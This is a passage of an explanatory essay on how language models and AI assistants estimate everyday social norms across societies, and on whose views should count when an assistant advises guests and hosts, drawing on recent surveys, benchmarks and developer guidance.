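Societies differed more in how much weight they gave these objections. The researchers measured what they call individualistic morality with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. People who choose disloyalty put protecting individuals above the cohesion of the group. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point went with ratings about 0.28 higher. Swedes would therefore be expected to rate the same conduct about 0.9 points more appropriate than Ethiopians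 do. The score accounted for 57% of the variation in how permissive societies were overall, although some of the dilemmas seem to have worked differently in different places.

The more individualistic societies were most lenient about vulgar acts and least lenient about acts that were inconsiderate or made no sense in the situation. An agent that adapted its norms from Ethiopia to Sweden by relaxing them all equally would therefore be too tolerant of someone shouting on a bus.

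Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations also appeared in a survey from 2000 to 2003. Across the 22 societies in the main comparison, norms had changed little since then, but the changes were consistent. Crying became more acceptable in every society, by 0.56 points on average, and listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in nearly all of them, by 0.48. Flirting became less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31. The researchers had predicted that people would become more tolerant of vulgar conduct as they cared less about purity, but people became less tolerant of it. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that people may now count giving offence as a kind of harm.

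At least 55% of the participants were students, and their average age was 27. The researchers recruited whomever they could reach, so the averages do not represent whole populations. The samples do reflect some known differences between societies; on religious belief, for example, they correlated at 0.81 with representative surveys. But views on manners can differ a good deal by age, as they did in the CBS News poll about shoes. A society's average also does not show how much its members disagree.

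### Predicting the average American

Language models are good at estimating how Americans, on average, rate everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers asked models to estimate the average ratings, then compared the models' errors with the distance between each participant's own ratings and the same averages. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than every participant, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

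The comparison favours the models because they were estimating an average while the people were giving their own opinions. Suppose half of Americans rate an act 0 and half rate it 9. A model that answers 4.5 makes no error, even though nobody holds that opinion, while every person who answers honestly is off by 4.5. A high score on this test therefore shows that a model can estimate the average opinion, but not that it can tell how widely opinions vary.

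A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), made the comparison fairer by asking 320 people to estimate the averages. The six models still clearly beat the average person. Averaging people's estimates removed much of the error because people made different mistakes, but averaging across models helped little because their mistakes were similar. The best estimates came from combining people with models. An agent that gets the same answer from three models has therefore learned little more than it would from one.

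Some of the mistakes were large. GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.73, but they rated it 6.43, perhaps because some of them were thinking of the Bible. It also greatly overestimated how acceptable Americans would find drinking water at a job interview.

### Estimating differences between societies

The models did much worse at estimating how societies differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 combinations in all 90 societies, and compared the estimates with the Global Study's results.

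The two main measures are the size ratio and the correlation. The size ratio is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies, divided by the standard deviation of the real averages. It equals 1 if the estimates vary as much as the real averages do. The correlation measures whether the model's estimates are higher for the societies where an act really is more acceptable. Suppose the average ratings of eating on a bus in three societies are −1, 0 and 1. If a model's estimates are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, its size ratio is only 0.4 but its correlation is 1. Estimates of 1, 0 and −1 would give a size ratio of 1 but a correlation of −1. The table gives averages over all the combinations.

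| Model | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises these figures only a little, to at most 0.54 and 0.40. The large number of students in the survey does not explain the poor match either. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' ratings, the correlation was 0.30.

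Within a single society, the same models' estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.83 to 0.87. Correlations this high require little knowledge of particular cultures. People everywhere rank the combinations similarly, so a model that ignored the name of the country would also do well.

Enlarging a model's differences to match the real ones would make the estimates worse, because the correlations are so low. The best simple correction multiplies each difference by the correlation divided by the size ratio, which for GPT-5 is roughly 0.27/0.49, or 0.55. If GPT-5 rates an act 0.4 points higher in one society than in the average society, an agent should expect a real difference of about 0.2. The agent should also remain almost as uncertain as it was before consulting the model, because a correlation of 0.27 reduces the standard deviation of its error by less than 4%.

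The models did better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In all four models, correlations were higher for conduct that people call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such conduct, though 15 behaviours are too few to be sure. If they are right, a model may predict norms about taking off shoes at the door, which people often write about, better than norms about how loudly to talk at dinner.

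Asking the models in the language of the survey instead of English raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12 in 16 societies. It also made the estimated differences larger, but not always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's size ratio rose from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the differences between them when asked in English or Arabic.

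The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These default answers were not especially close to Americans' survey ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched each model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A user who asks about a dinner without saying where it is will therefore probably get an answer based on the model's estimate of American norms.

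The models also estimated change poorly. Three of them correctly identified the direction of change over twenty years for 46% to 52% of the combinations. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%.

Stronger models have come out since this study, and they may do better. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, but it answered without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used, so we can't infer much from this comparison about whether newer models are improving.

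### Local norms and universal ones

An agent also needs to know which norms apply everywhere. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 3,323 norms. Annotators had labelled each norm as universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to a culture, such as the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice.

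When models had to label each norm local or universal, they called a local norm universal less than 8% of the time, but some often called universal norms local, and GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time. When asked about one country at a time, the models almost never tied a universal norm to a particular culture, but they linked up to 33% of the local norms to a country other than the one in the answer key. Some of those links may be correct, since neighbouring countries share customs and the chopstick rule also exists in Japan. The same model could give an agent opposite errors depending on the form of the question.

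Liang and colleagues also showed the models false statements about whom a norm binds. Excluding one model that refused the task, the models accepted the false statement or added a new error in 29% to 51% of cases. The six models that labelled over 97% of norms correctly still made one of these mistakes in 40% to 42% of cases. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and graded the answers, so these figures depend on how accurate GPT-5.5 is about customs.

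### Expecting too much punishment

An agent that learns from reactions needs to know how often people react at all. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans how different observers would respond to the norm violations in 450 Reddit stories, such as one about a man who wears his brother's underwear.

| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the person |
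|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Acquaintance or coworker | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, overestimated how harshly people would react. They predicted too much gossip and too many verbal confrontations, although most did expect more restraint from strangers. When the researchers asked what observers *should* do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models' answers were also more uniform. Their ratings of how strongly someone would feel emotions such as shame or anger clustered around the middle of the scale, while people's ratings covered the whole scale.

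The participants reported what they expected to happen, which may differ from what people do. Each story had only about six raters, and many involve wrongs more serious than a breach of etiquette. But an assistant that shared the models' bias would expect hosts to speak up, so in the earlier example it would be too quick to take the host's silence to mean that shoes were allowed.

### Giving models the norms

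A designer can supply the relevant norms with each question instead of relying on what a model learned in training. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one language model solely to write down the norms that apply to a situation. They started with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions and had another model write scenes in which somebody follows the norm, breaks it or has not yet acted. The first model learned to state the norm behind each scene. The model that answers the user is left unchanged and receives the norms the first model writes along with the user's question. If someone asks for advice about sunscreen, for example, the answer may also mention what local people expect visitors to wear.

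The researchers tested this on 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, using a small Qwen model to write the answers. "Coverage" is the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the benchmark's norms, and "faithfulness" is the average share of an answer's claims that match.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Small model trained on the same scenes | 58.8% | 39.1% |
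| Norms from a larger model, untrained | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms from the trained larger model (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Norms from Claude Opus 5.5, untrained | 84.3% | 49.4% |

Most of the gain in coverage came from having a larger model write out the norms first, while the special training mainly improved faithfulness. The improvement in faithfulness is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Luna graded the answers. When people graded a sample of 200, the larger model without that training did slightly better than NORMCRAFT if it had a few examples to follow.

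A more basic limitation for an agent dealing with disputed norms is that the system doesn't estimate how many people agree with the sentences it writes. It might write "guests take off their shoes" whether 95% of households have the rule or 55% do, so the agent would still need a probability. Faithfulness of 53.2% also means that nearly half of the claims in an average answer match none of the benchmark's norms.

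### Asking a model how far people disagree

The comparison across 90 societies also gives a rough idea of how much people in the same society disagree. GPT-5's estimates were off by 0.87 points on average from a society's average ratings, and about 55% of respondents were further from their compatriots' average than GPT-5 was. The typical respondent was therefore about 0.9 points away, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 if ratings follow a bell curve. The societies' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.6, judging by the models' spread and the size ratios. Careless answers explain part of the difference, but people seem to differ from their compatriots at least as much as societies differ from one another. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), which studies how models choose between custom and a person's own preference, also found variation within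 countries.

An agent that asks a model the same question hundreds of times and treats the answers as a sample of people will probably measure this disagreement poorly. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others, using 144 moral scenarios rated by 727 Americans and a survey of family values in 32 countries. Repeating the question 500 times was consistently among the worst methods. Repetition measures how random the model's output is, which need not match how much people disagree.

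Asking the model directly what share of people would give each answer, or what the standard deviation of their answers would be, usually worked better. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at 0.53, so they indicated moderately well which scenarios divide people. Its confidence in its own rating did not predict how far that rating was from the human average, and GPT-4o-mini made larger errors when it was more confident. An agent should therefore ask a model how much people disagree rather than infer it from the model's confidence. These results concern moral judgments and family values, so they may not fully apply to etiquette.

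A model can estimate the average rating well but the disagreement poorly, and the disagreement can determine what a guest should do. Suppose a model correctly estimates that hosts in a city give keeping one's shoes on an average rating of 1, which is mildly appropriate. About 2% of hosts rate it as inappropriate if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 18% do if it is 1.1. Suppose also that the hosts who rate it as inappropriate are the ones with a shoes-off rule, and that the consequences are the same as in the earlier example, where asking was best if the probability of a rule was between 0.1 and 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1.1, the guest should ask, but an assistant that assumed it was 0.5 would tell him to walk in with his shoes on.

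## Whose norms should count?

Even if an assistant knew exactly how many people in a city object to shoes indoors, it would still have to decide whose objection matters in a particular home. Suppose a host invites a guest to dinner. The guest's feet will be cold without shoes, but the host's flatmate, who wasn't consulted, vacuums the carpet. Most people in the neighbourhood may follow a different custom from all three. The assistant's owner also matters, and is the guest if it runs on his phone or the host if it is a robot that opens the door. The assistant's developer has already decided what it will do when these people disagree.

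### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Many proposals for ethical AI would have a system learn society's views and act on them, so that designers need not impose their own. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single view to learn, so designers must still decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them.

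Suppose two residents are expecting six guests. Both residents would mind shoes indoors a great deal, with a strength of 10 each. Five guests would mildly prefer to keep their shoes on, and the sixth would rather everyone took them off, all with a strength of 2. When the host raises the question in a group chat, four of the five say they are happy to take them off. (These figures are invented.)

| Who has standing | How the agent learns their views | How it combines them | Result |
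|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Asks privately | One vote each | Shoes off, 2 to 0 |
| Everyone at dinner | Asks privately | One vote each | Shoes on, 5 to 3 |
| Everyone at dinner | Reads the group chat | One vote each | Shoes off, 7 to 1 |
| Everyone at dinner | Asks privately | Adds up strengths | Shoes off, 22 to 10 |

Each choice can reverse the result while the other two stay the same. Baum's example of standing is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Faster driving saves them time but pollutes more, and one study found that the programming of such cars changed their energy efficiency by 13%. People outside the car bear some of the harm but have no say. An assistant that learned only from the guest who owns it would have the same fault. Standing can also extend to people who can't answer questions, such as a toddler who crawls on the carpet. Baum says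 a proxy has to speak for them, which means someone must choose the proxy.

People's views are hard to measure because they are inconsistent. An environmentalist may drive fast while believing that people should drive slowly, so a car would learn a different norm from watching her drive than from asking for her views. Some researchers prefer to use the views people would hold after careful reflection. Baum doubts that these are always better, and points out that careful reasoning led the philosopher David Benatar to conclude that it is wrong to have children.

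Counting how many people hold each view ignores how much they care, but adding up the strength of their feelings requires a common unit for different people, as it did for rival moral views. An agent can also combine views badly even if nobody chose a method for doing so. Baum blames the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay on its learning from every interaction, which let a small group of persistent users dominate. A household robot that learned this way would obey whichever resident corrected it most often. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that people could also manipulate society's values to bias the systems that learn from them.

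An agent left to work out who should count would have to consult somebody, and the answer could depend on whom it consulted. Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Guests may never get a say if only residents can decide whether they have one.

Baum concludes that designers must either defend their three choices or build in a fixed moral view, which raises similar questions about who matters. That seems right, but an agent can at least check how much the choices affect the result. In the example, three of the four methods favor taking shoes off. An assistant could calculate the result in several reasonable ways and consult the people involved only when the results differ.

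The agent should also distinguish between two kinds of aggregation. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik separate moral aggregation, which combines values and uncertain facts within one decision (as in maximising expected choice-worthiness), from social aggregation, which combines different people's views (as in a vote among flatmates). An agent that takes its moral credences from a poll uses social aggregation in place of moral aggregation, perhaps without its designers noticing.

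### Custom, consent and votes

The easiest policy for an agent is to follow local custom. It works when nobody is available to ask, and it lets hosts predict what a visitor will do. But "local" could mean a country, a street or a single flat. The CBS News poll showed that Americans commonly take off their shoes at home but usually don't require guests to. An agent that treated this habit as a rule everywhere would be enforcing it for hosts who don't want it. Custom also reflects the views of those who had the power to establish it. In the house where only the hired help go barefoot, the help probably didn't establish the custom.

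Letting the people affected decide avoids both problems. Its appeal comes from the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that affected communities should help define the criteria for judging an AI system, not just state their preferences. Even in one house, an assistant that asks what the residents are worried about may learn more than one that only asks "shoes on or off?" The residents may say that only the white rug matters, so guests can keep their shoes on in the kitchen.

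However, it is often unclear who is affected. Wearing shoes indoors, for example, can also affect the neighbour downstairs, who hears the footsteps. Consent can also be insincere, as when guests agree in front of the host to something they would reject in private. If the people affected disagree, the agent still needs a way to choose.

A vote produces a decision, but it lets the majority impose losses on everyone else. Adding up the strengths of people's preferences protects those who care a lot, though sometimes clumsily. Suppose one of the five guests who want to keep their shoes on has an ankle brace, and would lose 30 rather than 2 by taking his off. The total for shoes on rises from 10 to 38, which exceeds the 22 for shoes off, so everyone keeps their shoes on because one person needs to. It would be better to make an exception for him. The other four would lose 2 each, and if his shoes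 bother both residents and the sixth guest by 2 each, the total loss is 14, compared with 22 if everyone keeps their shoes on and 38 if everyone takes them off. An agent should therefore check whether everyone needs to follow the same rule before it counts votes.

Some disagreements must eventually be settled, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a safety policy that many users share. It proposes to judge such a policy by whether the communities it affects had authority over what the developers measured, how they combined conflicting views and when they were justified in imposing one rule. These decisions are close to Baum's choices, but the paper would give the power to make them to the public instead of the designer.

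### Evidence, compromise or principle

An agent should treat disagreements that have a correct answer differently from those that do not. Robinson's *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023) starts with two easy cases. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact, and an AI that knows the cinema is closed has no reason to give Alice's opinion any weight. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, so the AI should look for a fair compromise.

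Both kinds of disagreement can arise over taking shoes off at the door. Two guests who disagree about whether the host has a rule are like Alice and Bob, while a host who likes clean floors and a guest who likes warm feet are like Carla and Dan. But people who disagree about whether it is wrong to make household staff go barefoot are like neither pair, at least if moral questions have true answers, as Robinson assumes. They are not merely expressing tastes, yet nobody can check who is right by sending a message.

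Robinson describes three kinds of solution to moral disagreements. A moral solution applies a theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution, such as a vote, uses people's views to find a fair outcome. An epistemic solution treats those views as evidence of what is right, for instance by turning them into credences and maximising expected choice-worthiness.

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest. A designer who simply picks a moral theory may pick the wrong one. If the designer looks instead for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, people tend to agree on too little to answer the question. Philosophers can also ask what people would agree to behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but they disagree about the answer.

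It is harder to choose between the other two, compromise and treating people's views as evidence. Compromise is not clearly better at producing decisions that people will accept, because a vote can leave the losers as dissatisfied as any other method, and treating views as evidence can also give everyone's view equal weight. Robinson also doubts that combining many people's views by compromise gets close to the truth. If moral theories are like theories in physics, a public vote may yield only a "folk morality", as inaccurate as folk physics. Treating views as evidence should do at least as well, since its purpose is to find the truth. But people in a moral dispute often disagree about what counts as evidence, whereas Alice and Bob would agree on what counts as proof that the cinema is open. Both methods make an agent less predictable than a fixed principle would, because its advice depends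 on who is involved. A guest might have to take off his shoes at one dinner and not at the next in the same house, only because the guest list had changed.

An agent also cannot avoid the choice by asking people which method they prefer, because they may disagree about that too, and the agent would then need a method for settling that disagreement. Robinson concludes that designers must choose a starting point, and should choose the one with the least moral risk. That risk depends on how likely the agent is to get things morally wrong and how bad that would be.

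This gives sensible advice about the two households. A compromise over the host's carpet risks very little, since even a bad one only leaves somebody with cold feet. A compromise over the barefoot rule, such as letting the help wear shoes on alternate days, might still subject them to an indignity half the time, so an agent has more reason to ask whether the rule is wrong. But to compare the risks, the designer must already have some idea of how bad an indignity is, which is part of what people disagree about. Robinson acknowledges that the proposal does not clearly favour any of the three solutions. The argument also assumes that everyone knows who the affected people are and that they all count equally, though people who disagree about shoes at the door often disagree about those points too.

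### Appropriateness within a community

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) questions whether an AI should look for one set of values to align with. It argues that societies work because they have ways to prevent and resolve conflicts among people who want different things, not because their members share a deep goal. A shared sense of what is appropriate is one of those ways. An attempt to align an AI with everyone's values might therefore end with one group imposing its values on the others.

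What is appropriate depends on the community and the setting, so a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service representative. Leibo and colleagues also distinguish norms among strangers from norms among friends and relatives. Norms among strangers come from widespread patterns of approval and disapproval that one person cannot change. What is appropriate among friends and relatives depends on their history, and a single person can change it, as when friends start taking turns to pay for dinner. A guest who has eaten at the same house every week for ten years may have an understanding with the host that a poll of the city could not reveal. If so, an assistant should give more weight to their past dinners than to the country's customs.

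This account explains why neither the town nor the developer should settle a rule between two old friends. It is less helpful when a community's rule is bad. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can also stabilise bad behaviour. The barefoot rule might be appropriate by the household's standards, supported by disapproval whenever a cleaner puts on shoes. An agent that asked only what was appropriate there would help enforce it. The agent could instead ask what the cleaners think is appropriate among themselves, but it would then have to choose between two communities in the same house, and the theory does not determine which should prevail.

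A follow-up, *Societal and technological progress* (2025), proposes that communities should shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority, each with a defined role. For example, a regulator could forbid an assistant from helping to humiliate employees but leave rules about carpets to the residents. This division is reasonable, but someone has to decide where the wider society's limits lie, and a minority may have little influence over that decision.

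### When custom conflicts with a preference

Borah and colleagues tested how language models handle such conflicts. In their benchmark, PACT, a person must choose between following a country's custom and doing what they prefer. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host to begin or start while the food is hot. The prompt included both the custom and the preference, so it tested how a model weighs them rather than whether it knows the custom. Varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people produced 318,720 cases. About two fifths came from a collection of etiquette stories from 75 countries, and the rest came from Wikipedia statements about customs in 149 countries.

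The table shows how often each model allowed the personal preference.

| Model | Etiquette stories | Customs from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21% | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 1% |

Llama's rate varied from 33% to 78% across the paper's analyses, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between the two most permissive models and Mistral, which almost always followed custom. Two users asking the same question could get opposite advice if their assistants ran on different models. Training models to follow instructions made Llama much more willing to allow preferences and Mistral less willing.

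The researchers also varied which person favoured the custom and which favoured the personal option. Larger versions of the open models chose the personal option in 1.9% of cases when the other person, such as the host, favoured the custom. They chose it in 8.7% when the other person favoured the personal option but the one who had to act favoured the custom. When both favoured the personal option, the models still chose it only 26.2% of the time. In about three quarters of those cases, then, they chose a national custom that neither of the two people wanted to follow. Other people may have been present in some scenes, and the models had to choose one of two options and could not suggest a compromise. Even so, an assistant with this tendency would tell a guest to take off his shoes just after the host had said she would rather he didn't.

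Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of the scenarios. For each, participants said what they would do and what most people where the scene was set would consider appropriate. The 4,098 usable answers differed depending on whether the scene was in the participant's own country. "Agreement" here is the share of people who chose the more popular of the two options, so it cannot fall below 50%.

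| Scene set in | Would follow the custom | Said the custom was appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66% | 69% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 75% | 78% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79% | 74% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about their own country. The researchers suggest that customs seem more negotiable to those who live with them. The instructions also told participants that one option followed local expectations, and people who knew little else about a country may have agreed because they trusted that label. When the scene was a home in Afghanistan, for example, everyone asked chose to take off their shoes and wait for a seat. Agreement among outsiders is therefore weak evidence that a rule is settled, and an agent that counted their answers would tend to become more confident for a bad reason.

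The two questions also produced different answers, which illustrates Baum's problem of measurement. In Brazil, participants chose the personal preference in 42% of answers when asked what they would do, but in only 30% when asked what people would consider appropriate. In South Africa, the figures were 34% and 41%, so participants there were stricter with themselves than they thought others would be. An agent that asked South Africans what they would do would therefore learn a stricter norm than one that asked what people would consider appropriate.

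The models often picked the same option as most people, but were poor at telling which scenarios divided people. The researchers tested this by having each model answer as people of different nationalities, ages and genders, and checking whether its answers varied most where real people disagreed most. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Some errors were large. For example, the models always chose to give up a seat on a bus in Argentina, while 73% of people preferred to stay seated.

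Most of these models were small, and the order of the options affected some of them. When asked what it would personally do, OLMo chose the custom 42% of the time if it was option A and 88% if it was option B. Larger models may track disagreement better, especially when asked directly how divided people are, as GPT-5 did for moral scenarios. But an assistant that relied on role-played opinions to decide whether a rule was disputed would often be wrong.

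### Visitors and customs that burden one group

The models allowed personal preferences more often for foreigners, in up to 17% of cases when the person acting came from another country, compared with about 12% when both people came from the same one. People seem to expect more of themselves abroad, since participants were more willing to follow a custom in a distant country than in their own. The comparison is rough, because the models judged other people's conduct and the participants answered about their own. But it suggests that a traveller may want an assistant to help her follow a local custom even when the assistant would tend to excuse her from it.

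A visitor can be expected to follow a house rule without having a say in it. Someone who comes for one evening has little claim to change how a family runs its house, but does have a claim not to be harmed or humiliated there. An agent could therefore let the residents choose the general rule while giving full weight to a visitor's need for an exception. The guest with the ankle brace would keep his shoes on even if everyone else there voted against him.

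A harder case is a custom that requires something of only one group. In one PACT scenario, a woman from the United States visiting a home in Afghanistan is about to go out with the family. She can cover her hair completely or wear a loose scarf around her neck. A vote that included men would give a say to people who do not have to cover their hair. A vote among local women alone might also mislead, since some may sincerely support the custom while others may be afraid to oppose it. Across all scenarios, the models were on average less than one percentage point more lenient towards women, but PACT did not test whether they detected when a custom applied only to women.

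The assistant can tell the visitor what the family expects, and what could happen to her or to them if she goes out uncovered, without saying that the rule is fair. That is usually what she needs to know at the door. If the family asked the assistant to remind their daughters of the rule every morning, the rule's fairness would matter more, because the assistant would be helping to enforce it. Built-in moral rules may not distinguish these cases if, like Olson's, they apply to the conduct a custom requires rather than to who imposes it on whom.

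An agent could look for customs of this kind by asking whom a rule burdens, whether those people helped make it and what happens to them if they refuse to follow it. A shoes-off rule for everyone raises little concern, because the residents follow it themselves and a guest who refuses can go home. The barefoot rule for household staff raises more, because the people who wrote it are exempt and anyone who refuses may lose their job. An agent can use the answers to judge when majority support should count for less, but not to conclude that a rule is wrong, because teachers may have good reasons for rules that burden students.

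### Norms for machines

So far, the agent has been advising people about their own conduct, but a norm for people may apply differently when the agent itself acts. For example, a delivery robot with muddy wheels may arrive at a home where the host asks visitors to take off their shoes. If the rule is meant to protect the carpet, it covers the robot too. If taking off one's shoes is a way to show respect, wiping the wheels may not satisfy the rule.

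*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. Rules about how to behave in a restaurant apply only between people, because a chatbot does not eat in restaurants. A Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited applies in both cases. People may also expect an AI to be more deferential than a person would be, and may feel less need to return its favours. The researchers tested three older models on open-ended requests and found violations of both kinds of norm, at rates from 4% to 23%. Other language models judged the violations, and the researchers say human experts still need to check those judgments.

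An assistant can correctly apply a norm for people's conduct while breaking a norm for its own. For example, it might correctly tell a guest to take off his shoes but lecture him about it in a tone he would resent from a machine.

People may also judge the same act differently when a machine does it for someone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with samples chosen to represent the British and American populations. In the first, 1,153 Britons considered a game in which one player divides £10 with another, who must accept the result. Half of them read that the first player had delegated the decision to a language model. Participants rated how appropriate each possible division was, on a scale from −1 to 1. They earned a bonus if a randomly chosen rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to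 report what they thought others believed rather than their own opinion.

Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But people rated eight of the eleven possible divisions lower when a model had made them than when a person had. The rating dropped by 0.21 points for giving away £4, and by 0.20 points even for the equal split.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer, which would leave both players with nothing. They found it about as appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer as for a person to do so, so they did not seem to object to a machine enforcing fairness on someone's behalf. When the offer came from a model, they considered it more acceptable for a person to reject it, but the difference was clear only for generous offers of at least 60% of the money. The researchers had predicted a larger difference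 for stingy offers.

An agent therefore cannot assume that a human norm applies unchanged to machines just because people name the same ideal for both. If the first result applied to manners, a host might find a request for an exception ruder from a guest's assistant than from the guest. Nobody tested that, and dividing money with a stranger is very different from having dinner with a friend. In the meantime, an assistant could avoid the risk by drafting the message and letting the guest send it.

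### What developers tell their assistants

Developers have already made some of these choices in published guidance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, has Claude act on instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Claude should also care about other people's interests, but it need not follow their instructions. On a guest's phone, the assistant would therefore act on the guest's instructions and only consider the host's interests.

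The constitution asks Claude to approach ethics without dogma and with calibrated uncertainty between moral views, which fits Robinson's epistemic solution. But where ethical traditions disagree, it favours the strands that emphasise cooperation, compromise and conduct acceptable to a wide range of people, which is closer to a compromise solution. It also sets a strong default of behaving in conventional, expected ways. For shoes, these instructions all support asking the host or following the house rule. They conflict in the house with the barefoot help, where following the rule is conventional but the help might be among the people who could not accept it.

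The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank developers' instructions, which in turn outrank users'. On moral questions, the assistant should generally provide context, including laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, without taking a side, though it may answer plainly on fundamental human rights. Under this approach, the assistant uses local custom mainly to inform the user.

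An account of how practices vary around the world suits someone who wants to understand a custom before a trip. It is less useful to a guest at the door who needs to know what to do now. The assistant would help him more by telling him that the host decides whether shoes are allowed on the carpet and offering to ask her.
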